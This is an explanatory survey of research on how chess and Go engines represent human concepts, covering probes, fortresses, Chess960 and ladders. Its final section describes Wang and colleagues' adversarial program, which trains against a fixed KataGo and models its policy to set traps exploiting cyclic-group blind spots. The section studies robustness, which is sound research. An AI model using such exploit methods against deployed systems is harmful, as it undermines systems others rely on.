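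Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, and 13 such changes with eight gains, two losses and a total of 11 can't have a standard error much below 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so it probably isn't just luck, but the evidence is a good deal weaker than the published figure suggests. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

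A bigger worry is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas the student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions. By Phase 3, every player had seen a dozen or more puzzles in which the natural move was often wrong. Players could have raised their scores just by learning to distrust the natural move, without grasping any particular concept.

Schut and colleagues also raise this possibility. They reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves all the time, so a few surprising examples should affect them less than they would affect weaker players. This is plausible, but the first grandmaster solved none of 12 puzzles before the teaching, so being used to looking for such moves was evidently not enough to solve them. The researchers add that players may overthink and that puzzles vary in difficulty, which matters when a score depends on four of them.

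A modest improvement to the design would be to have each player also solve Phase 3 puzzles for a concept that only another player had studied. If scores rose as much on the unstudied concept as on the studied ones, the players had learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style. If scores rose only on the studied concepts, the case that players had learned those specific concepts would be much stronger.

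Even that wouldn't show whether a player had learned the idea that **u** encodes, because the players saw only boards and moves. Many ideas are consistent with four examples, just as many directions are consistent with 50 inequalities, and a player needs only one that yields the right move. In the bishop puzzle, someone could score the point by playing 9.Bg5 just to provoke a weakness, without seeing the queen sacrifice. A player who understood the idea might also fail to score by choosing a different move that is about as good.

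People have also learned the attack on KataGo by studying an adversary's games. Success is easier to judge in this case because they can try to beat KataGo with the attack.

The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* relates the method to eliciting latent knowledge. It cites Collin Burns's argument that finding concepts without human labels should still work on superhuman systems, at least in typical cases. The chess result supports a small part of that argument. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that must answer a definite question, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, whereas Schut's method returns an unnamed direction and a set of positions that illustrate it, and a person must then work out what the direction means.

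### Explanations written without looking inside

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) want to explain in plain language why an engine prefers one move to another. Their method, BinProp, uses a language model to write motifs, which are short Python functions that take a board and return true or false.

To build a collection of motifs, the program tests each proposal on 100,000 positions that Stockfish rates as clearly better for the player to move and 100,000 that it rates as clearly worse. A motif's separation is

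Δ = (share of better positions where it is true) − (share of worse positions where it is true)

For "the player to move is ahead in material", the shares are 61.5% and 5.5%, so Δ is 56 percentage points. The program rejects a motif if Δ is one point or less, or if the motif mostly repeats one with a higher Δ. The language model receives this feedback and generates another attempt, for 100 rounds.

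To explain a particular move, BinProp uses Stockfish to play out continuations after that move and after a weaker alternative. It then picks motifs that have a high Δ and tend to be true in the continuations after the move but false in those after the alternative. Another call to a language model turns these motifs into sentences.

Press and Golubev score a motif on 24 unseen positions: eight that follow the better move, eight that follow the weaker one, and eight "nearby negatives", where the player starts with the better move but later loses the advantage. The score is the motif's lowest accuracy across the three groups. This gives a low score to explanations like "Black has a pawn on d6", which may separate the first two groups by accident but usually stays true in the nearby negatives. When they asked Anthropic's Fable 5 for motifs directly, it averaged 3.1%. With BinProp it averaged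 29.6%, the best of the eight models they tested.

These percentages are useful for comparing methods, but they don't show that a typical motif captures why the move is good. A function that flipped a coin for every board would average about 35% on this score, since it would get roughly half of each group right and rarely do very badly on any of them. Real motifs tend to give the same answer on similar boards, so they often get a whole group wrong and score zero.

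In the human study, 15 titled masters compared explanations from BinProp with explanations from direct prompting and chose the one that better explained why a position favoured one side. They preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%. On questions where all the masters agreed, the figure was 74.6%, but that interval also includes 50%. The masters were weaker than the players in Schut's study; nine were FIDE Masters, two ranks below grandmaster. Press and Golubev measured which explanation the masters preferred but did not test whether they found better moves afterwards.

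BinProp uses chess engines only to generate moves and evaluate positions, and doesn't read a network's activations. Press and Golubev say that their score doesn't measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning. The motifs also come from language models that learned about chess from human writing, and most of the collections include familiar ideas such as extra material and the bishop pair. BinProp can combine those ideas in new ways, but it is poorly suited to finding an idea unique to AlphaZero.

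Press and Golubev also tested an older method that looks inside a network. It probes Leela Chess Zero for 21 known concepts, and a language model writes a commentary based on the five most relevant. With Fable 5 writing the commentary, the method scored 5.1%. Part of the shortfall may come from translating the commentary into code for scoring. But even an accurate report of what a network encodes can explain poorly why a move works, if its concepts are too general to distinguish one continuation from another.

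An explanation can help players understand a move without showing why the agent chose it. Press and Golubev compared the positions that follow AlphaGo's move 37 with those that follow three alternatives suggested by KataGo, and found three motifs that hold only after move 37. Reading about these motifs might well help a Go player understand the move better. But the motifs came from language models and the continuations from present-day analysis, so the explanation would be the same if AlphaGo had chosen the move for some other reason.

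## Chess fortresses and shuffled starting positions

Chess players also have ideas that strong programs handle badly. The best-known is the fortress, a position in which the side with more material can never break through. Recognising a fortress means knowing that no sequence of moves will break through, which is difficult to establish by examining moves one at a time.

### The Penrose position

The mathematician Roger Penrose composed a well-known example. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and White is to move.

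```
     a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
8    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7    p  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6    k  p  P  .  .  .  .  .
5    q  r  p  .  b  .  .  .
4    r  p  P  .  .  b  .  .
3    p  P  .  .  .  .  b  .
2    P  .  .  .  K  .  .  .
1    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

Black is ahead by a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn, or 29 points on the textbook scale. But only the bishops can move. Other pieces block the queen, rooks and pawns, and the king can't move to b7 because White's pawn on c6 attacks that square.

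Black's three bishops can only move on dark squares. White's king and pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can't capture the pawns or check the king. White can draw by moving the king between light squares forever, as long as White doesn't capture a rook or push the c6 pawn, either of which would give Black's pieces room.

A person can work this out without calculating long variations. ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) gives the scores of two conventional engines. Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead, and Houdini 5 put Black 24.91 pawns ahead after looking 34 half-moves deep (a half-move is one move by one player). Chess allows a draw after 100 half-moves without a capture or a pawn move, but that was far beyond Houdini's search, and Black keeps the extra material throughout those 34 half-moves.

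The number of bishops matters because an engine can also find a draw by detecting repeated positions. If White's king stays on light squares, the king and bishops have at most 650 arrangements with one bishop and 65,000 with three. This probably explains why Fritz found the draw within seconds when ChessBase removed two of the three bishops, but did not find it in a reasonable time when only one was removed.

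A wrong evaluation doesn't always lead to a wrong move. ChessBase's follow-up, *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, describes engines that defend White's side perfectly while showing Black 25 to 30 pawns ahead. The error matters more when a player has to give up material to build a fortress, because an engine that evaluates the resulting position as lost will avoid it.

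### AlphaZero on 53 puzzles

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on 53 positions of this kind, including the Penrose position, a second Penrose puzzle, variations on both, and other fortresses and blocked positions. AlphaZero had to estimate the result of each position on a scale where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. Its estimate after searching counted as correct if it was within 0.25 of the true value.

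To find out why the puzzles are hard, the researchers used a reduced training setup and gave AlphaZero a million visits per position. They then retrained it with half of its self-play games starting from puzzle positions, without ever giving it the solutions.

| Puzzle positions used in training | Positions tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole set | 3.64% |
| The whole set | The whole set | 96.23% |
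| 36 chosen at random | The other 17 | 88.24% |
| 36, with no version of the Penrose position above | That position and its 16 variations | 11.76% |

Zahavy and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero struggles with these positions because it doesn't encounter similar ones when it plays itself from the normal starting position. The Penrose position fits this explanation well, because Black can only have three dark-squared bishops after promoting at least two pawns to bishops, and players almost always promote to a queen.

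Overvaluing material does not fully explain AlphaZero's network outputs. In the Penrose position, the ordinarily trained agent's value head predicts a win, apparently for White, who has only a king and four pawns. The search then changes the estimate to a loss. After training on the puzzles, both estimates correctly indicate a draw.

The 88.24% is less impressive than it looks, because 46 of the 53 positions are draws and a program that called every position a draw would score 87%. AlphaZero could have done well on the held-out puzzles by learning that positions with this sort of blocked structure are usually drawn. It didn't learn to call every strange position a draw, though, since it got only two of the 17 positions in the last row right, and 15 of them are draws.

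Training on the puzzles therefore shows that the network and its training method can learn to evaluate these positions, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero acquired the human concept. A person who understands why one fortress holds can often apply the idea to a fortress with a different arrangement of pieces, and AlphaZero mostly failed to do that.

A better test would use pairs of positions that look alike but have different results. The puzzle set contains some. In the second Penrose puzzle, for example, removing Black's bishop from c8 lets another bishop move out of the way, so the trapped black king escapes and the draw becomes a loss for White. A program should change its answer if it recognises the fortress for the right reason, rather than having only learned to associate locked pawns with draws.

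### A team of different players

If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on more varied games might help even without the puzzle positions. Zahavy and colleagues tested this by training a team of ten players within one network. An extra input tells the network which player it is currently playing as. Players 1 to 9 receive a reward that combines the game's result with a bonus for playing differently from their teammates:

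reward = λ · result + (1 − λ) · bonus

bonus = (1 − (D/ℓ)³) · **φ** · (**ψ**_own − **ψ**_nearest)

**φ** records where the pieces stand now, and **ψ** is the average of those records over a player's games. D is the distance between the player's average and its most similar teammate's, ℓ is the distance the designers want, and λ sets the balance between winning and variety.

Suppose a player has its king on g1 in 60% of positions and its nearest teammate does in 40%. If the distance D between them is half of ℓ, having the king on g1 adds 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175 to the bonus. The bonus falls to zero when D reaches ℓ and turns negative beyond that, which keeps the players from becoming so different that they play badly. Player 0 gets no bonus and trains only to win, but it shares the network with the others.

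None of these agents trained on the puzzle positions. The scores below come from the larger, standard training setup with 100 million visits per position, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3.64% above.

| Agent | Correct on the 53 puzzles |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 45.28% |
| Player 0 alone | 50.31% |
| Team, with a rule choosing one player's answer | 49.69% |
| Team, counting a puzzle if any player is right | 54.72% |
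| Stockfish 15, with 20 minutes per move | 56.6% |

The larger training setup seems to matter more than the team. With a million visits, the same number as in the first experiment, standard AlphaZero already solved 40.88%. A hundred times more search added only about four percentage points. The larger setup processes four times as many positions per training step and draws them from a wider range of games. Either difference could explain the improvement.

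Variety provides a smaller benefit. Player 0's lead over AlphaZero is fewer than three puzzles and is based on a single training run of each agent. The 54.72% score is an upper limit, because choosing the right player requires already knowing the answer. The practical rule did no better than player 0. The evidence for variety is stronger on a separate set of 200 difficult puzzles, where the rule scored 77.57% and AlphaZero scored 66.03%.

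Zahavy and colleagues also tested Crystal, a version of Stockfish with hand-written code for detecting fortresses. With two minutes per move, Crystal solved 54.48% of the fortress set, compared with 42.3% for Stockfish 15. With 20 minutes, the scores were closer, at 58.49% for Crystal and 56.6% for Stockfish. The fortress code seems to save a lot of search on at least some of these positions, but even Crystal would have scored higher by always answering "draw".

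### Fortresses in engine games

Networks trained on self-play recognise some fortresses. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe a game in which Leela Chess Zero built one against Stockfish from a losing position. They gave a position from the game to a related network trained on 500 million self-play games. Without search, this network estimated a 76.3% chance of a draw and gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8%. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still scored its own side seven pawns ahead. For more than 100 moves, its score stayed above three pawns, which normally means a near-certain win.

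Stockfish still had this weakness in 2025. In *Man and machine*, McShane (2025) describes a game from April of that year in which Leela gave up its queen to close the position. Stockfish had rated the position before the sacrifice as essentially a certain win, but its heavy pieces could not break through, and the game was drawn after 132 moves.

People chose these examples because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often either engine gets fortresses right. We can't use tournament results either, because fortresses are too rare to affect those results much. Stockfish won the match that McShane describes, while *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leela, after adopting a new network design, won three large engine tournaments that included Stockfish.

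Leela's games are evidence that self-play can produce something like the concept of a fortress. The networks probably learn to recognise the kinds of fortress that occur in their training games and generalise poorly to composed ones. KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups may be a similar case. This remains a guess for chess, since nobody has shown that Leela and a human player recognise the same features in the fortresses they both judge correctly.

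### Chess concepts with the pieces shuffled

Chess960 is a milder test with unfamiliar positions. The pieces on each side's back rank start in one of 960 arrangements, while the pawns start on their usual squares and the rules are almost unchanged. Memorised openings no longer apply, but concepts such as knight outposts and control of the centre keep the same meaning as in standard chess.

Lomasov and colleagues used Chess960 to test the large chess network in which they had found that concepts fade in the later layers. They collected 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each of six concepts, and had strong players label them. They fitted probes to standard positions and tested them on both standard and Chess960 positions. The table gives accuracies for their best-performing probe, a sparse direction in the activations much like those Schut and colleagues used.

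| Concept | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.68% | 74.59% | −11.09 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.60% | 75.83% | −8.77 |
| Knight outposts | 83.60% | 72.36% | −11.24 |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.29% | 76.53% | −6.76 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.33% | 71.25% | −7.08 |
| Control of the centre | 77.19% | 72.91% | −4.28 |

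The other two kinds of probe also did worse on Chess960 for every concept. Across all three kinds, the drops range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Only four of the 18 drops exceed ten points, although the paper's summary reports a drop of 10–20%.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts, which is a stronger claim than these results support. If the network had only memorised standard positions, this probe's accuracy should fall close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it stays above 70% for every concept.

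The lost accuracy could also come from the probe, which may partly rely on patterns that accompany a concept less often in Chess960, such as the pawn structures around a knight outpost. The Chess960 positions had different annotators from the standard ones, so some of the drop may come from differences in labelling.

Lomasov and colleagues fitted new probes to Chess960 positions, which should be able to find a concept even if it takes a different form there. Accuracy was between 65.61% and 76.46%, no better on average than with the probes from standard chess. But each new probe had only about 32 positive examples to learn from, in a layer with 1,024 activations, so it could easily miss a concept that the network represents. A few thousand labelled Chess960 positions would make a low score much more informative.

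### A network trained to imitate Stockfish

This network never played against itself, so the results also don't show what self-play teaches. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained it on positions from ten million human games on Lichess. They used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning for every legal move in each position, which gave them about 15 billion examples. The network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates.

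Human ideas could enter this training through the positions, which came from moves people chose, and through Stockfish 16's evaluation network, which had learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. Finding human concepts in the imitating network is therefore less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero. We also can't use the weaker showing of the imitating network's concepts in Chess960 to infer how AlphaZero's would fare there. AlphaZero's training games also started from the standard position, so it could have a similar weakness, but that would need a direct test.

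Evidence from actual play is mixed. Ruoss and colleagues tested a much smaller network of the same kind, with nine million parameters, in Chess960, and its rating fell sharply, from 2054 to 1539. We can't tell from this drop which concepts failed, if any did. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another network, with 270 million parameters and also trained on Stockfish's evaluations, that plays legal moves and finds good ones in positions very unlike its training data. At least some of what these networks learn carries over to unfamiliar positions, even if their concepts are less reliable there.

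## Go terms and ladders in networks trained by self-play

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's first program to learn Go without human games, offered an early chance to see how many of the concepts Go players have named can be learned through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a training run of about three days in which the program played 4.9 million games against itself at 1,600 visits per move.

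### What AlphaGo Zero learned, and when

Silver and colleagues dated some of what they saw in the games.

| Hours of training | What the games look like |
|---|---|
| 3 | The program tries greedily to capture stones, as a human beginner does |
| 10 | Its favourite corner sequence contains a weak move |
| 19 | It shows the basics of life and death, influence and territory |
| 36 | It is stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
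| 47 | Its favourite corner sequence is one that professionals also play |
| 70 | It plays balanced games with several battles at once |

The early focus on captures resembles the way the AlphaZero chess network learned about material early in training. Silver and colleagues also list tactics, the endgame, capturing races (in which two groups each try to take the other's last liberty first) and ko (in which players could take turns recapturing a single stone forever if the rules allowed it). DeepMind (2017) described the result as thousands of years of human knowledge accumulated in a few days. Surprisingly, AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, although they are among the first elements of Go that people learn.

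These are expert readings of the games, since one co-author is Fan Hui, the European champion whom an earlier version of AlphaGo had beaten. But Silver and colleagues don't say what would count as understanding a concept, and good play can come from the search as well as the network.

Corner sequences are easier to date, because a researcher can look for them in the game records. Silver and colleagues picked five joseki, the standard corner sequences that people play, and noted when each first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's self-play. A sequence's first appearance is weak evidence that the program has learned it, because a short sequence can turn up by chance in millions of games with added noise. How often the program plays it is more informative. At 47 hours of training, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone deep inside a corner that the opponent has only loosely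 claimed. Professionals often play this sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later preferred a variation that was new to them.

These preferences don't show that the human version was worse, because Silver and colleagues traced them in only one training run, and different runs may settle on different moves of similar strength. AlphaZero's chess runs, for example, split evenly between two replies to the Ruy Lopez that are probably about equally good.

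Facebook's researchers saw a similar departure from human play in ELF OpenGo, their open-source version of AlphaZero for Go. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) compared the network's preferred moves with those in 1,000 professional games. Agreement reached about 46% after 125,000 training steps and then levelled off, although the program kept getting stronger for most of the 1.5-million-step run.

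Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict moves from human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from that of human players. AlphaGo Zero could still share many human concepts, since two players can both see that a group is weak and choose different ways to defend it.

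### Turning a teacher's comments into labels

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) looked for human concepts inside two Go networks. They took their labels from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games move by move. The collection includes 9,524 games on the full-sized board, with 458,182 comments and a median of 14 words per comment.

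Tomlin and colleagues chose the 30 most common Go terms in the comments and labelled each position yes or no for each term, depending on whether its comment used that term. If a reviewer criticises a move's shape and warns that it leaves the opponent sente (the initiative), the position gets a yes for "shape" and "sente" and a no for the other 28. The researchers also labelled the positions for 60 control words, such as "the", "good" and "looking".

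Labels like these are noisy because reviewers mention things that never happened in the game and leave out what both players already know. A comment that a group is not alive also produces the same label as a comment that it is alive. So the probe predicts what an experienced player would find worth mentioning.

For comparison, Tomlin and colleagues wrote rules that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board. A wall, for example, is a row or column of at least four touching stones of one colour.

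One of the two networks learned by imitation from 228,000 games and played about as well as a fairly strong amateur. The other was the ELF OpenGo network. The researchers fitted linear probes to every layer of both networks and to the raw input. They scored each probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe gives a higher output to a random position with the label than to a random position without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The table shows the best layer's score for ten of the terms.

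| Term | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Reading (calculating a sequence ahead) | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Alive | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Territory | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Life | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Up (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The average over all 30 terms is 0.68 for the imitation network and 0.70 for the self-play network. The self-play network scores higher on 24 terms, lower on two and the same on four. On the four board patterns, the imitation network averages 0.96 and the self-play network 0.98.

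### What the comparison can and can't tell us

These probes work at least as well on a network that never saw a human game as on one that learned only from human games. This is good evidence against the idea that human concepts appear in networks only because the training data contains human moves.

The two networks' scores across words have a correlation of 0.97, but this is weaker evidence that they represent the same concepts than it may seem, because some of the agreement comes from the words themselves. For example, reviewers often use "up" in its everyday sense, so the word is hard to predict from any network.

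Some of the highest scores may also reflect the stage of the game. Pincers and joseki both belong mostly to the opening, so a probe could predict them fairly well by counting the stones on the board, which a weighted sum of the raw input can do. Since the input counts as one of the layers, a high score isn't enough to show that a network learned anything. Tomlin and colleagues found that the terms were much easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained copy, but they don't report the same check for ELF OpenGo. The probes for the terms also tend to work best in the middle and later layers of both networks, which suggests that training contributed something in both.

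The self-play network's small lead can't be attributed to self-play, because the networks differ in too many other ways. ELF OpenGo is far stronger and has a different architecture. Its input includes recent positions, while the imitation network's input includes each stone's liberties and information about ko. The recent positions might explain ELF OpenGo's better score for "ko", but probably not its better score for "overplay" (0.70 against 0.64).

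AlphaGo Zero and its counterpart trained on human games share an architecture, so comparing them would have been much cleaner, but DeepMind has not released them. Someone could train a similar pair with open-source code and run the same probes on both.

Networks can learn concepts through imitation that they were not explicitly taught. A comment on Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) describes a small network trained only to predict human moves. Some of its activations formed a map that a Go player would recognise as predicted territory, although its training included no scores or results.

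Better labels would also help. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) studies programs that prove whether a group lives, and recommends such proofs as an exact standard for evaluating and interpreting AlphaZero-style programs. A probe fitted to solved positions could test whether a network represents whether a group is alive, whereas the scores for "alive" above partly measure when reviewers mention it.

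Among the four patterns, ladders had by far the lowest scores in both networks. Tomlin and colleagues connect this with the well-known trouble Go programs have with ladders. But their rule only detects a move that takes a group from one liberty to exactly two, away from the edge. The rule depends on nearby stones and doesn't test whether the ladder works, which is the difficult part.

### A ladder, move by move

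The diagram shows a seven-by-seven board, where X is Black and O is White. The numbers give the order of the moves that follow, odd for Black and even for White.

```
     A   B   C   D   E   F   G
1    .   .   .   .   .   .   .
2    .   .   X   .   .   .   .
3    .   X   O   1   .   .   .
4    .   X   2   4   5   .   .
5    .   .   3   6   8   9   .
6    .   .   .   7   10  12  13
7    .   .   .   .   11  14  15
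```

White's stone on C3 starts with two liberties, C4 and D3. Black takes D3 and threatens to capture the stone, which Go players call atari. White runs to C4, which gives the group two liberties again, and Black takes one of them at C5. White runs to D4, Black blocks at E4, and the chase continues along the diagonal. When White reaches F7, the edge of the board leaves the group with one liberty. Black fills it and captures eight stones.

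White has to keep running or lose the group at once, and Black usually has only one correct move until the ladder reaches the edge. For example, if Black answered White's C4 with D4 instead of C5, White would run to C5 and have three liberties.

Now suppose White already had a stone on F6. The first nine moves are the same, but White's tenth move connects to that stone, giving the group three liberties. Black can no longer give atari, and White threatens to play F4, which would put two black stones in atari at once. The stone on F6 is called a ladder breaker. Black needs to notice it before playing the first move, because a failed ladder leaves Black with a string of weak stones.

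On a full-sized board, the same ladder would last 63 moves and capture 32 stones. The Australian amateur xela, who tests a Go program in the forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*, also puts the length of a ladder at about 60 moves. People can read a ladder this long without imagining every move because they know that the pattern repeats. They can follow the diagonal with their eyes and check what lies on it.

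### Why networks find this hard

The networks in AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo combine information from neighbouring points. Each block applies two filters that cover three by three points, so information can travel at most two points per block in any direction. Points on opposite sides of the board are up to 18 steps apart, so information needs nine blocks to cross it. A network with 20 blocks is deep enough for that, but it can't work through a 63-move ladder at one move per block, so it needs a shortcut like the one human players use.

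Without a shortcut, the search can read a ladder only by following it to the end. Suppose the search sends 90% of its visits to the correct move at each step. After 60 moves, about 0.2% of the visits are still on the right line, or three out of 1,600. If it sends 80%, 1,600 visits reach about 33 moves deep, and four times as many visits add only about six moves. The search therefore needs a policy head that is already confident about ladder moves.

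Training may give the policy head little chance to become confident about ladders. Strong players rarely play a ladder out, because both sides can usually see who would win, so a program that begins to understand ladders will play out fewer long ones to learn from. Partial knowledge may also help little. A program learning about life and death can start with small groups and gain something from each case it masters. But reading the first 20 moves of a long ladder correctly doesn't show whether there is a breaker at move 40.

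### ELF OpenGo on a hundred ladders

Tian and colleagues collected 100 ladder scenarios and measured how often ELF OpenGo made mistakes in them at different points in training. The mistake rate fluctuated widely but tended to fall while the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, stayed fixed. Each time the researchers lowered the learning rate, the program got worse at ladders before recovering.

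The program still made ladder mistakes late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move generally helped but did not eliminate them, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Tian and colleagues conclude that the network never fully mastered ladders, despite about 20 million games of self-play.

This hardly affected its results against people. An earlier ELF OpenGo model, using about 80,000 visits per move, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In some of those games its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign of weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals couldn't keep the advantage.

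Tian and colleagues suspect that the network memorises specific situations because its architecture is poorly suited to learning the general rule. Facebook AI's announcement (2019) likewise describes the learning as brute force and says that bots fail to generalise from individual ladders. Although the mistake rate can't show what the network computes, the fluctuations fit this account, since a network that had learned a general rule would be less likely to lose it when the learning rate changed.

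### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Du looked inside the strongest Leela Zero network, which has 40 blocks, and studied it without search. Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero and is a different program from Leela Chess Zero. Its input contains the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it is, but no information about ladders.

Du generated 50 pairs of positions in which Black could continue a ladder. The two positions in each pair were identical except that one contained a ladder breaker. The policy head gave the ladder move a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it. The network can therefore distinguish a working ladder from a broken one, at least in simple cases.

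To find out where this judgement forms, Du used activation patching, as in the Leela Chess Zero experiments, to copy activations from the board with a breaker into the run without one, and measured

effect = (L_patched − L_clear) / (L_broken − L_clear)

where L is the logarithm of the ladder move's probability. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network treated the ladder as fully broken.

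After each block, the network holds 256 numbers for every point on the board. A channel consists of one of these numbers at each of the 361 points, so a researcher can view it as a picture of the board. Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks changes 1,805 numbers. This had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to lowering the ladder move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

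The network's choice of move therefore depends on the information in this channel. The judgement also forms early. In one of Du's examples, information from the breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder move, and the channel shows a clear difference almost as soon as that is possible.

However, when Du moved a black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, channel 118 looked nearly the same, even though the policy head's output changed completely. The channel therefore doesn't represent a ladder, but it may represent something closer to "there is a stone along this diagonal", which other parts of the network then combine with the local position. If so, Leela Zero uses much the same shortcut as a person who follows the diagonal by eye.

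The shortcut seems to work over a narrower range of ladder lengths than the human one. Du used ladders of only two starting lengths because the network was much worse at judging shorter and longer ones. For a person, a ladder that has already run for a while is easier to read, since fewer moves remain. Du thinks the network does worse on long ladders because they are so rare in its training games.

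Leela Zero handles ladders in all four diagonal directions about equally well, but it seems to have learned a separate mechanism for each, whereas a person who understands a ladder in one direction understands it in the others. Du studied one direction in detail, and two other researchers found similar early channels for the other three.

In these results, Leela Zero falls somewhere between memorising individual positions and learning the general rule. The results come from artificial positions with the simplest kind of breaker. Du also could not fully explain how channel 118 forms. The 154 combinations of block and channel that seemed most important for forming it reproduced only about 40% of its effect.

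### KataGo's remedies

Wu avoided the problem in KataGo by including the results of a ladder search in the network's input. An ordinary program can read a ladder with little computation because there are few moves to consider. It plays the forced moves on a copy of the board until the group escapes or runs out of liberties. Du chose to study Leela Zero instead because a network whose input already shows which stones a ladder can capture does not need to compute this itself.

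The input is especially useful when the network plays without search, because it then has no other way to look 60 moves ahead. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, one recent KataGo network plays at the level of a weak professional.

Wu's other hand-built inputs include liberty counts, a number that depends on White's extra points, and markers for "pass-alive" areas. A pass-alive group, such as one with two finished eyes, survives even if its owner never answers an attack.

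To count a group's liberties, a network has to gather them from every part of the group, which may wind across the board. The commenter who described the territory map points to positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group has one liberty left. The commenter thinks such networks learn many rules of thumb that almost always work. The commenter also doubts that experts think of liberties as the literal count. If the opponent must make a preparatory move before filling a liberty, a group with two liberties takes three moves to capture, and strong players would treat it as having three.

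KataGo's developers also used targeted training for Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long and complicated opening joseki that strong programs used to misplay. They added lines from it to KataGo's training as starting positions, so that these lines would come up often enough for the program to learn them.

These additions bring human knowledge into KataGo in different ways. The ladder input gives it the result of reading a ladder, so its good play in simple ladders is almost no evidence of what a network learns from self-play. The liberty counts follow directly from the rules, though a person still had to decide that they were worth counting. The opening lines give KataGo positions to start from, but it has to find the best continuations by playing against itself. What it learns from those positions is still evidence about self-play, although a person first had to notice the gap in its play.

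Wu estimates that KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo. The hand-built inputs were only one of several changes that contributed to this gain, so the figure doesn't show how much the inputs alone helped.

A correct ladder input isn't enough to determine whether a ladder should be played. Lee Sedol once played out a broken ladder in a professional game because the chase helped him capture stones elsewhere. In *A very simple game*, a discussion on the Online Go Server forum, a player reports analyzing this game with Leela Zero and KataGo and seeing a sudden change of evaluation in both. One game at an amateur's analysis settings is weak evidence, but it illustrates that the input doesn't include a ladder's value. KataGo still has to learn that value, just as it has to learn whether most groups are alive, including the ring-shaped ones it misjudges.

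## How an adversary beats KataGo by capturing a cyclic group

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed version of KataGo, the victim. The adversary learned to exploit KataGo's misjudgment of cyclic groups, which are connected groups whose stones form a closed ring around other stones. The researchers had not known about this weakness beforehand. Their results date from 2022 and 2023 and apply to the KataGo networks of that time. KataGo's developer has since added such positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that later networks still lost to new versions of the attack.

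### Training against a fixed opponent

The adversary has the same basic parts as KataGo: a policy head, a value head and a tree search. The main difference is that it plays every training game against a copy of KataGo that doesn't learn, a method Wang and colleagues call victim-play. The adversary trains only on positions where it is its own turn, because training on KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo. It can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read the network's weights.

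The adversary also uses a modified tree search. It picks its own moves by the usual rule but samples the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy head. An ordinary search uses one network for both players, so it models the opponent as finding the replies that this network rates highly, which is a poor assumption for an agent that wins by setting traps.

Suppose a trap wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo defends, and KataGo's policy head gives the defence a 5% probability. An ordinary search would soon find that the defence is the opponent's best reply and value the trap at close to −1. The adversary's search values it at about 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, so the adversary sets the trap.

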